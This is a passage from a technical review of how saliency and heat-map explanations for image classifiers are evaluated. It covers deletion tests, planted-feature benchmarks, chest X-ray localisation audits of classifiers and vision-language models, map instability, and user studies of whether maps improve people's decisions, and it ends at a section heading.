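Poolpol and colleagues examined how much the filling matters for a vision transformer. Their classifier labels an MRI scan of one breast as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It processes the scan slice by slice with a pretrained transformer and combines the slices with a second transformer. They split 1,022 scans into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The classifier's test accuracy was a mediocre 0.57, and it found only 53% of the malignant cases.

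They tested seven methods: last-layer attention, attention rollout, gradient attention rollout, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, and two others that combine attention with gradients, Grad-SAM and GMAR. They removed image patches in steps of 5%, in four ways. The first two filled patches with black or white, using values ten standard deviations below or above the mean, outside the range of the test scans. The third filled them with the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stopped the transformer from attending to the patches, so their content never entered the computation.

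The table gives the average deletion areas for the methods that make class-specific maps. Lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
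| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black filling, the maps' areas range from 0.346 to 0.358 and a random order gets 0.355, so no map looks much better than random. With attention masking, the two best maps reach 0.336 against 0.512 for random, a difference far outside the margins of error. The areas for those two methods hardly change across the columns. The random order's area changes most, because black patches damage the prediction wherever they are.

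The random order's 0.355 supports this explanation. If the classifier gave the same three probabilities for every scan, the average over the three classes would be one third, because the probabilities add up to 1. A result only just above that suggests that the first few black patches made the output nearly independent of the scan, after which it hardly matters which patch is removed next. Poolpol and colleagues also blame the unfamiliar values, and they consider attention masking the most principled of the four. It is probably the fairest test here, but it works only on transformers, and a scan with missing patches may still be unfamiliar to the network.

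Even with attention masking, no method is clearly best. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tie on deletion. Grad-CAM is slightly ahead on insertion, at 0.637 against 0.621, while gradient attention rollout is slightly ahead when only the first 30% of removals are counted. The paper's tables are inconsistent on GMAR's deletion area with attention masking, which is 0.412 in one and about 0.445 in another.

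The table leaves out last-layer attention and attention rollout because they produce the same map for every class. A deletion curve follows the probability of a single class, which puts such maps at a disadvantage. In the earlier photograph of the dog and the car mirror, the map may correctly mark the mirror because it matters to the "car mirror" score. But removing the mirror raises the probability of "dog", so the map does worse on a deletion test for "dog".

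For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the other methods by averaging each method's maps over the three classes. These versions use the size of the gradients and ignore their sign.

| Method | Deletion, class-specific | Deletion, class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
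| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |

In the second column, simple attention maps do about as well as most of the gradient methods, and Grad-CAM's 0.475 is barely better than the random order's 0.512. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore seems to come from being given the class under test. Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that averaging is the best way to make a class-agnostic map, so Grad-CAM's score may partly reflect a poor conversion. Either way, the class-specific figures are the relevant ones for someone who wants to know why the classifier chose "malignant".

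The study covers one task, one network and 116 test scans, so its ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. The classifier's low accuracy is less of a problem, since a map can be faithful to a bad model. A random control is probably important elsewhere too. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), which identifies trees from photographs of bark, reports a deletion area of 0.298 for Grad-CAM on 200 images, only slightly better than the 0.342 for a random order. The insertion areas differ more, at 0.476 and 0.354. *BarkNet-Lite* attributes the modest gap to evidence spread across the whole trunk, in which case even a perfect map couldn't do much better than random.

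### Planting the decisive feature

With ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance which regions a network uses. Zhou and colleagues built a dataset to solve this problem. They collected photographs of two easily confused bird species and reassigned every label by coin flip, so the species no longer predicted the label. They then chose one of the two labels and altered every image that had it, for example by adding a watermark or by blurring or brightening part of the image. Finally, they trained networks to predict the new labels. A network that doesn't use the alteration should get about half the test images right. If it gets more than 95% right, it must be using the altered area.

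The coin flip is necessary because a network doesn't always use a clue that predicts the label perfectly. An earlier benchmark put dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched their labels and assumed that a correct map would mark the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone, so that assumption might have been wrong.

They trained 100 networks, 70% of which passed the 95% mark. For those they computed the share of each map's total value that fell inside the altered area $F$, where $s_i$ is the map's value for pixel $i$:

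$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

The share of a map's total attribution that falls inside the altered area should be close to 100%, since nothing outside the area helps to predict the label. None of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved that consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the altered area covered 40% of the image. A map with the same value everywhere would have scored 40%.

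However, faint speckle across the rest of the image can greatly lower this measure. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of an image, and the map gives each of its pixels a value of 10 and every other pixel a value of 1. The watermark would stand out clearly, but its share would be only $0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95)$, or 34%. A low share therefore proves that the map assigns credit to irrelevant pixels, but a viewer might still spot the watermark.

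In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) address the problem of unfamiliar images more thoroughly. They computer-generated 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each defined by its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To test the importance of the beak, they render the same bird again without it, which leaves no hole or painted patch in the picture. They also train the network on birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that has all the remaining parts, so that a bird without a beak is not a new kind of image for it.

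One of Hesse and colleagues' tests removes each part in turn, measures how far the class score drops, and compares the drops with the total value that the map gives each part. This assumes that each part affects the score independently. If the wings and the tail can each identify the species alone, removing either may barely change the score, and the test would give both a "true" importance near zero. Another test avoids this problem by listing every set of parts that is enough to identify the species and comparing the map with the set it matches best. They also tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, but these hardly changed the results because the networks learned to ignore them.

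The benchmark in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some shapes are very small, which is difficult for methods that enlarge a coarse grid. The paper assumes that a network trained on these images bases its decision on the shape, which is reasonable if the backgrounds carry no clue to the class. But a network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a faithful map would then leave most of the triangle dark.

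Such tests can expose a faulty method, but passing them doesn't guarantee that a method will work on a network trained on natural photographs. *AttributionLab* (2023), which also uses fully synthetic settings, acknowledges that they may seem primitive and recommends them as a laboratory check before a method goes into use. On real images, an experimenter can test a suspected region directly, without a heat map. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compares the drop in the classifier's score with the average drop when up to five areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast are filled in. A larger drop for the lesion shows that the classifier relies on it more than on ordinary tissue.

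## How convincing maps mislead

People rarely see a deletion score beside a heat map, so they tend to judge the map by whether it looks sensible. Much of the evidence on how this misleads them comes from chest X-rays, because radiologists have marked the location of disease in several public collections of scans.

### One region, two classes

Near-identical maps for two classes, like Rudin's husky maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", can both be faithful. For example, a toy network might use the same fur map for "dog" and "cat", with a weight of 1 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat".

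| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" map | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "Cat" map | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Either map, divided by its highest value | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Fur counts more than three times as much towards "dog" as towards "cat". But the two maps look the same when their colour scales are stretched separately. Someone who sees only the "cat" map may conclude that the network detected something catlike about the animal's head.

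Real networks combine many feature maps, so an exact match is unlikely, but two classes that share their strongest features will have similar maps. A flute has little in common with a husky, so the similarity of their maps probably comes less from shared features than from a method that mostly traces edges or loses class-specific information as it works back to the pixels.

### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

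A doctor can compare a heat map with their own reading of the scan. In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues made this comparison systematically for seven saliency methods and ten chest X-ray findings, such as fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. According to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, they trained an ensemble of 30 networks for each combination of method and network type. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines, and three radiologists from Vietnam drew a second set for comparison.

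The maps consistently did worse than the radiologists, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. In Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*, Rajpurkar calls saliency maps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

A later study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), reports Grad-CAM results for two networks on 520 findings. The map's brightest point fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and for 38.1% with a vision transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. On scans from two Vietnamese hospitals, the networks' rates were lower, at 32.7% and 22.4%.

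A map that misses the outlined disease may still be faithful, because the classifier may be using something outside the outline. A hit doesn't prove that the classifier used the disease, either. If it did, its maps should hit more often on findings it flagged than on findings in general. DenseNet-121's maps did, hitting 68.7% of flagged findings and 54.1% of all findings. The vision transformer's maps hit 15.1% of flagged findings and 36.8% of all findings, so they must have hit more often on findings the network failed to flag. A hit is therefore poor evidence that this network detected anything.

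### The right place for the wrong reason

Anyone can guess where an enlarged heart is on a chest X-ray without seeing the image, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. A program can do something similar by averaging the regions that radiologists marked for a condition on earlier scans, then using the result as a template to mark the same region on every new scan. If a condition appears at the base of the right lung in 80 of 100 patients, a template that marks this area will be right 80 times. A model whose maps are also right 80 times may not be using the individual scans to locate the condition.

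A map can highlight the correct region even when the model's answer is wrong. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) is the developer's own account of a model that drafts radiology reports. On a set of chest X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists, the model attended to the correct region in 90.2% of cases but gave the expected answer in only 61.2%, so a correctly placed map accompanied a wrong answer in at least 29% of cases. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) warn of this combination in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*

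The developer takes the gap as evidence that the maps reflect the model's use of the image. But the maps also change with the question. For the same X-ray, a question about a collapsed lung and one about rib fractures produce different maps. The model could therefore choose which part of the body to mark from the question alone. Ruling this out would require comparing the 90.2% with the score of a template based only on the question.

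Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad made such a comparison in an audit that the medical imaging conference MICCAI accepted for 2026. They examined four vision-language models, which take an image and text and reply in text: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the results in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026) ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps"). MAIRA-2's maps agreed best with the radiologists' regions, followed by MedGemma's and then the two LLaVA models'. But on typical cases, the maps were no more accurate than simple templates built from averaged data.

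When the disease looked clearly different from the average picture, the maps of MAIRA-2 and MedGemma did follow the individual scan. These atypical cases are informative because a template fails on them. The audit therefore shows that a well-placed map on a typical scan isn't enough to tell whether the two models used the image, but it doesn't show that they ignore it.

The New Indian Express reports that the maps in the audit became less accurate when the researchers removed diagnostic information. The principal investigator, Syed Faizan, thinks that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. This would fit the finding in *XBench* (2025) that vision-language models that recognise diseases better also locate them better. However, those models could also do better at both tasks because they are better at detecting visual features.

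Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern without heat maps in *Beyond Diagnosis*. They asked GPT-4 to locate diseases on chest X-rays. The model did well on diseases with a fixed anatomical location and struggled with those that can appear almost anywhere.

Two radiologists in the Hyderabad audit also compared the maps on 124 cases and rated MedGemma's above MAIRA-2's, the reverse of the overlap ranking. The researchers suggest that a radiologist often needs to see the area around an abnormality to judge its extent, so a broader map can be more useful. This is plausible, but there were only two readers, and neither news report gives the size of the difference. A broad map also makes it harder to tell what the model used. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026), the maps for a small nodule or mass covered whole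 areas of lung, so it is unclear whether the models had detected the nodule at all.

Other results for MedGemma are less favourable. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) measured how much of the box around a disease the model's attention covered, and found an average of 0.037, compared with 0.042 for a shifted box and 0.052 for a random one far away. Two ordinary classifiers trained on X-rays clearly beat a shuffled control on every measure, so X-rays themselves don't seem to be the problem. The Hyderabad result may still be right, because a vision-language model has many layers of attention, which can be turned into a map in many ways.

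In the extreme case, the image has no influence on the answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems with yes-or-no questions, swapping the X-ray while keeping the question. One system, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" every time, whichever X-ray it received. A program could still draw the system's attention as a heat map over the lungs, but nothing in the lungs would have affected the answer. Four systems did use the image, yet they left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged when the new X-ray had the opposite label.

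Comparing maps for the same label across different scans could also reveal a template. If the map for "pneumothorax" highlights the same corner of the chest in one patient after another, it shows the viewer only where the condition usually occurs.

### Shortcuts found and missed

Heat maps have exposed some shortcuts. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used them to find a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's tag. This shortcut was relatively easy to spot because the tag was visible, had a definite place in the picture, and was clearly not part of the horse.

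Other shortcuts are harder to spot. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted artificial signals in training images and confirmed that the trained models relied on those signals. They then tested whether explanations, including saliency maps, would reveal the signal to someone who didn't already know what it was. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals such as a blurred background.

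A blur is hard to see on a heat map because it has no region of its own. Suppose every dog photograph in a training set had a blurred street behind the dog. A classifier could learn to predict "dog" wherever a sharp shape meets a soft background. A faithful map would mark that boundary, which is also the dog's outline, so the map would look like a good explanation. Nothing on the map would lead a viewer to suspect the blur, but a viewer who did could test for it by sharpening the background and running the classifier again.

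Adebayo and colleagues also found cases where saliency maps wrongly suggested that a model depended on a planted signal. One possible cause is that some maps tend to highlight sharp edges. A tag has many sharp edges, so these maps may highlight it whether or not the classifier uses it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes scoring different kinds of explanation on this task by comparing those of models that have learned a shortcut with those of models that haven't. Both papers could be right, because a map may contain traces of a shortcut that a program can detect by comparing two sets of models, but that a person wouldn't notice with only one model and no shortcut-free version of it.

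A map is therefore a reasonable way to spot a possible visible shortcut, such as a tag in the image. Covering the tag or pasting it onto a picture of something else can then test whether the classifier relies on it. An ordinary-looking map is much weaker evidence that a classifier has no shortcut.

### Different maps for nearly the same image

A heat map can change completely when the image and the prediction hardly change. Suppose the "dog" score is the larger of two signals, one from the ear at 1.01 and one from the muzzle at 1.00. Only the ear signal affects the score, so a gradient map marks only the ear. If a slight change in lighting then raises the muzzle signal to 1.02, the score rises to 1.02 and the label stays the same, but the map now marks only the muzzle.

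Both maps are correct for very small changes, since each shows the signal that determined the score at that moment. They mislead a viewer who sees only one and concludes that the other part of the dog doesn't matter. Many convolutional networks contain thousands of steps that keep only the largest of several signals. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2019 that a deliberate search can find changes too small to notice that alter the map without changing the label.

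Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, relate this instability to how sharply the score curves. They analyse a network with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $H$ is a smooth function. Its gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, and for two nearby images $x$ and $x'$ the gradients differ by at most

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)| \; \|w\|^2 \; \|x' - x\|$$

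The second derivative $H''$ measures how quickly the slope of $H$ changes. A small change in the image can change the map only slightly where $H$ is nearly straight, but it can change the map a lot where $H$ bends sharply.

The single-layer case leaves out the most misleading kind of change, where the map moves from the ear to the muzzle. Its gradient is always the same pattern $w$ multiplied by a number, so the map can only get stronger or weaker. A network needs at least two competing signals for the map to move. The bound still supports the general idea that a smoother network should have steadier maps.

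### Training for steadier maps

Bhusal and colleagues therefore change how the network learns and keep the usual map methods. They start from adversarial training, in which a program looks for the small change $\delta$ to each training image that most increases the network's error $\mathcal{L}$, and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

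Here $y$ is the correct label and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. The method also uses feature-map smoothing. After an early block of layers, the network blurs each feature map slightly, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals.

They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing on three collections. The third, ImageNette, consists of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. Concentration runs from 0, when every pixel in the map has the same value, to 1, when only one pixel is non-zero. Instability is the relative change in the map divided by the change in the raw class scores, measured for the nearby image that makes this ratio largest while keeping the same label. The table gives both measures for plain gradient maps.

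| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Concentration, Fashion MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Concentration, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Concentration, ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Instability, Fashion MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
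| Instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Instability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps more concentrated but, on this measure, less stable. Smoothing with a Gaussian blur restored some of the stability, but the maps were still slightly less stable than those of an ordinary network on all three datasets. The main comparison for Integrated Gradients shows the same pattern, although another table in the paper gives a different figure for CIFAR-10, which would make the maps more stable with smoothing than with ordinary training. When a median filter replaced the Gaussian blur, plain gradient maps were more stable than with ordinary training on Fashion MNIST and ImageNette.

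In a simpler test, Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to images without changing the predictions. The maps of ordinary networks changed most, adversarial training made them steadier, and smoothing helped further. The two tests' results may differ partly because the instability measure divides the change in the map by the change in the raw scores. Suppose a map changes by 10% while the raw scores move by 0.1, which gives an instability of 1. If training makes the scores move by only 0.05, the same change in the map gives an instability of 2. Adversarial training aims to keep the predictions stable, so it could raise the measure without making the maps change more.

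The steadier maps did about as well on ROAD as the others. With smoothing, the plain gradient's score on ImageNette rose from 0.13 to 0.19 (higher is better), while Integrated Gradients' score on Fashion MNIST fell from 0.32 to 0.28. The serious drawback is lower accuracy. On ImageNette, the error rose from 3.7% to 33.4%, which few people would accept for a clearer heat map. The new maps also explain a new network, so they don't help someone who needs to understand a classifier already in use.

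In a survey, 65 graduate students rated their trust in the classification on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 with the ordinary network's maps and 3.14 with the smoothed network's maps, although the smoothed network was about ten percentage points less accurate on the collections used.

### Colour scales and enlarged grids

Accurate numbers can mislead when they are displayed as a picture. Keeping only the values above a fixed percentile can make weak evidence look strong, as can stretching the colour scale. To measure how MedGemma's attention overlaps with disease, *PSF-Med* (2026) averages the attention into a 16 by 16 grid, enlarges it to the size of the X-ray, and keeps the top 10%. This is a reasonable way to compare areas of equal size, but a doctor shown such maps would see a tenth of every scan highlighted, including scans of healthy people.

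The highlighted tenth may also receive only slightly more attention per cell than the rest of the image. If 26 of the 256 cells each receive 0.41% of the attention and the other 230 each receive about 0.39%, the picture shows a few bright regions on a dark background, even though about 89% of the attention went to the dark part.

Enlarging the grid can also misplace the evidence. On an X-ray 1,024 pixels wide, each of the 16 columns covers 64 pixels. Suppose that one cell has a value of 1 and all its neighbours have 0. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, puts the full value at the centre of the cell and lets it fall in a straight line to 0 at the centre of the next cell. This has three effects:

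- The bright spot spreads over an area 128 pixels wide and 128 high, four times the area of the cell.
- It peaks at the centre of the cell even if the nodule is in a corner.
- Just across the border, in a neighbouring cell with a value of 0, the picture still shows almost half of the full brightness.

A viewer might therefore think that the model had marked a rib next to the nodule, or that it had located the nodule to within a few pixels. Drawing the cells as plain squares would prevent both mistakes, though the picture would be uglier. A colour bar with the original numbers, and one scale for all the classes being compared, would fix the stretched colours. In the toy example, the "cat" map would then peak at 0.9 and the "dog" map at 3, so the two would no longer look the same.

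## What heat maps do to people's decisions

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies, from 52 publications, of how heat maps affect people's decisions. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without a map, 26 (55%) found that maps helped, 33 (70%) found no effect and 14 (30%) found that maps made people do worse. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can find different effects in different conditions.

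The counts show how often each result turned up, but not how large the effects were. Müller didn't exclude studies for poor quality, and only 53% of those she included reported a statistical analysis. She excluded image retrieval, so the review doesn't cover experiments like the Kitware group's user studies of image search.

### Judging the classifier and judging the image

Müller separates tasks about the AI, such as predicting a classifier's answer, from tasks about the image, such as naming a bird or finding a tumour. Maps helped with tasks about the AI mostly when the classifier was wrong, but helped with tasks about the image only when it was right.

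Someone guessing what a classifier will call the photograph of the dog and the car mirror would say "dog" without any help, because the dog is obvious. A map can hardly improve on that guess if the classifier does answer "dog", but if the classifier answers "car mirror", a map that marks only the mirror could lead the person to the right guess. Müller cites a similar suggestion, that maps help people separate what they find easy from what the classifier finds easy.

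When someone is trying to name an unfamiliar bird and the classifier is right, its heat map may highlight the wing bar that identifies the species. But if the classifier is wrong, the map may highlight an irrelevant feature or make the wrong name look well founded. Müller describes a 2019 study in which maps improved doctors' diagnoses when a disease was present but led them to diagnose it when it was absent.

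Maps consistently helped people learn to tell similar categories apart. Learners who received maps as feedback during training did better on a later test. This makes sense, because beginners often don't know where to look. The overall pattern Müller reports is plausible, but it comes from comparing separate studies that also differed in images, participants and map methods.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

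Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. About half judged everyday ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. Each user answered 30 scored questions and could only accept or reject the label. Some other systems let users edit the heat map or compare candidate classes.

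Every user saw the photograph, the label from ResNet-34 (an older network) and the network's confidence in that label. One group saw only these, while other groups also saw a heat map or the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the pixels that maximise confidence in the class), or from a program that marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. The table shows the average share of correct decisions.

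| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Everyday photographs | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday photographs, the similar photographs helped users significantly more than Grad-CAM. On dogs, users shown either Extremal Perturbation or the similar photographs did significantly worse than those shown only the label and confidence.

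These averages come from an unusually difficult set of images. The classifier had mislabelled two-thirds of them, and in half of those cases the researchers had slightly altered the pixels to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, better than any group did on dogs. On altered photographs of dogs, every kind of explanation tended to make users accept the wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the heat maps often covered a large part of the dog without picking out a feature that distinguishes its breed.

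The maps look more useful when the results are weighted by how often each kind of unaltered photograph occurs. On everyday photographs, a program that accepted labels above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. Users who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw a heat map reached up to 88.8%. But users shown the map made without the classifier also beat the program by at least about six points, so much of the gain may not have come from explaining the classifier. On dog photographs, users with heat maps did worse than the program's 81.1%, while those shown similar photographs reached 82.9%.

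Nguyen and colleagues repeated the everyday task with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used similar photographs averaged 76.7%. The groups were very small, and no researcher worked without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether Grad-CAM helped or hindered them.

### Predicting what the classifier will say

Heat maps could also help people learn how a classifier behaves, so that they can predict its answers later without a map. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs. Some saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw one during the test, so the maps couldn't give away the answers.

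The analysis covered three pairs of classes, with about 240 people for each. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. Half of its answers in the examples were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help. A second classifier distinguished two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

Usefulness is the accuracy of people who studied with maps divided by the accuracy of people who studied without them. Participants who studied with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted the husky and wolf classifier's answers 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for those without maps, which gives Grad-CAM a usefulness score of 1.34. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

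| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Sliding block | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map of conspicuous places, no classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The last row is a control, in case any coloured overlay makes people pay more attention. The control produced no clear benefit, so the gains on huskies and wolves probably came from information about the classifier.

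No method helped with the foxes, even though understanding a classifier's mistakes is one of the main reasons for using maps. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A participant who sees the background marked can still work out the rule when snow and fur look different, but this is harder with two similar foxes. They also found that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. This supports their explanation, but the comparison covers only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways.

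### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied how readily people believe a classifier when they see an explanation, in 19 experiments with 50 participants each. The experiments covered Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation. Participants saw no class names, so they couldn't use what they already knew about the classes.

In one task, participants saw a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps for bird species, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. If half the predictions were correct, their accuracy would be 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On ImageNet photographs, they believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones.

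Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Participants trusted wrong predictions far too often, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that trust the maps created, because it had no group without maps. Kim and colleagues left out such a group because the class names were hidden, so its members would have had no information to base their answers on. Participants may also have trusted the predictions because they assumed that a classifier is usually right.

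In another task, participants saw maps for four candidate classes and were asked to choose the correct one, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on bird images, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. When they were asked instead which class the classifier had chosen, they identified its wrong choices 53.6% of the time. Participants could therefore infer something about the classifier's preference from the maps, but this helped them identify the bird only when the classifier was right.

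*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, since such ratings can vary greatly from person to person. This criticism applies to explanations that compare parts of an image with training examples. It doesn't affect the four-way choice with Grad-CAM, where participants only had to pick a class.

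### Why automatic scores predict usefulness poorly

In all three experiments, automatic scores for the maps were poor predictors of how well people did with them. Colin and colleagues compared usefulness with the deletion score and found a weak relationship that was, if anything, negative. Some of the least useful methods for the husky and leaf tasks were among the best on deletion. A map can score well on deletion and still leave a person unsure which feature of the marked pixels mattered.

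Other scores measure how well a map overlaps with a human-drawn box. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.22 between three such scores and people's accuracy, and Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation. Nguyen and colleagues' figures cover only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, so accuracy meant accepting a correct label, and the figures don't show whether well-placed maps helped people reject wrong ones.

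Overlap with the object is a poor guide to usefulness for a simple reason. To help someone detect errors, a map has to look different when the classifier is wrong. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{map on object})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{map on object})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{map on object} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{map on object} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

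Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, so the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. If its map always marks the object, whether the classifier is right or wrong, seeing the map doesn't change those odds. The map gets a perfect score for location but doesn't help a user spot errors. Now suppose the map marks the object in 90% of correct cases and 60% of wrong ones. A map on the object then raises the odds to 6 to 1, or 86%, while a map elsewhere lowers them to 1 to 1, or 50%.

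The position of a heat map can indicate whether a classification is likely to be correct. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* examined four programs that classify polyps in images of the bowel. All four were more accurate when the heat map covered more of the polyp. The study didn't test whether doctors can use this to spot mistakes.

### Trust and accuracy

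People like heat maps even when the maps don't improve their decisions. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists called the heat map one of the most essential features of a chest X-ray system. One said it "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for a hobby or science, and 10.9% for high-risk ones, such as self-driving cars.

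Higher trust improves decisions only under certain conditions. Let $p$ be the share of predictions that are right, $a_r$ the share of right predictions that a user accepts, and $a_w$ the share of wrong ones. The user's accuracy is

$$A = p\,a_r + (1 - p)(1 - a_w)$$

If a map makes the user accept correct and wrong predictions more often by the same amount $t$, the accuracy of the user's decisions changes by $(2p - 1)\,t$, where $p$ is the share of predictions that are correct. With a classifier that is right 80% of the time, a 10-percentage-point rise in acceptance raises the user's accuracy by 6 points. If half the predictions are wrong, the user's accuracy doesn't change. If two-thirds are wrong, as in the image set used by Nguyen and colleagues, the same rise lowers it by about 3 points.

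A heat map can appear to improve people's decisions just by making them agree more often with an accurate classifier. They could get the same benefit by accepting every answer, but they would then accept every error too. To help people do better than the classifier alone, a map has to make them reject more of the classifier's wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones.

Some studies in Müller's review found that maps had the opposite effect or that their content hardly mattered. In one, maps made people agree more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones. In another, people estimating ages from photographs of faces did equally well with normal and distorted maps.

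### Studies with clinicians

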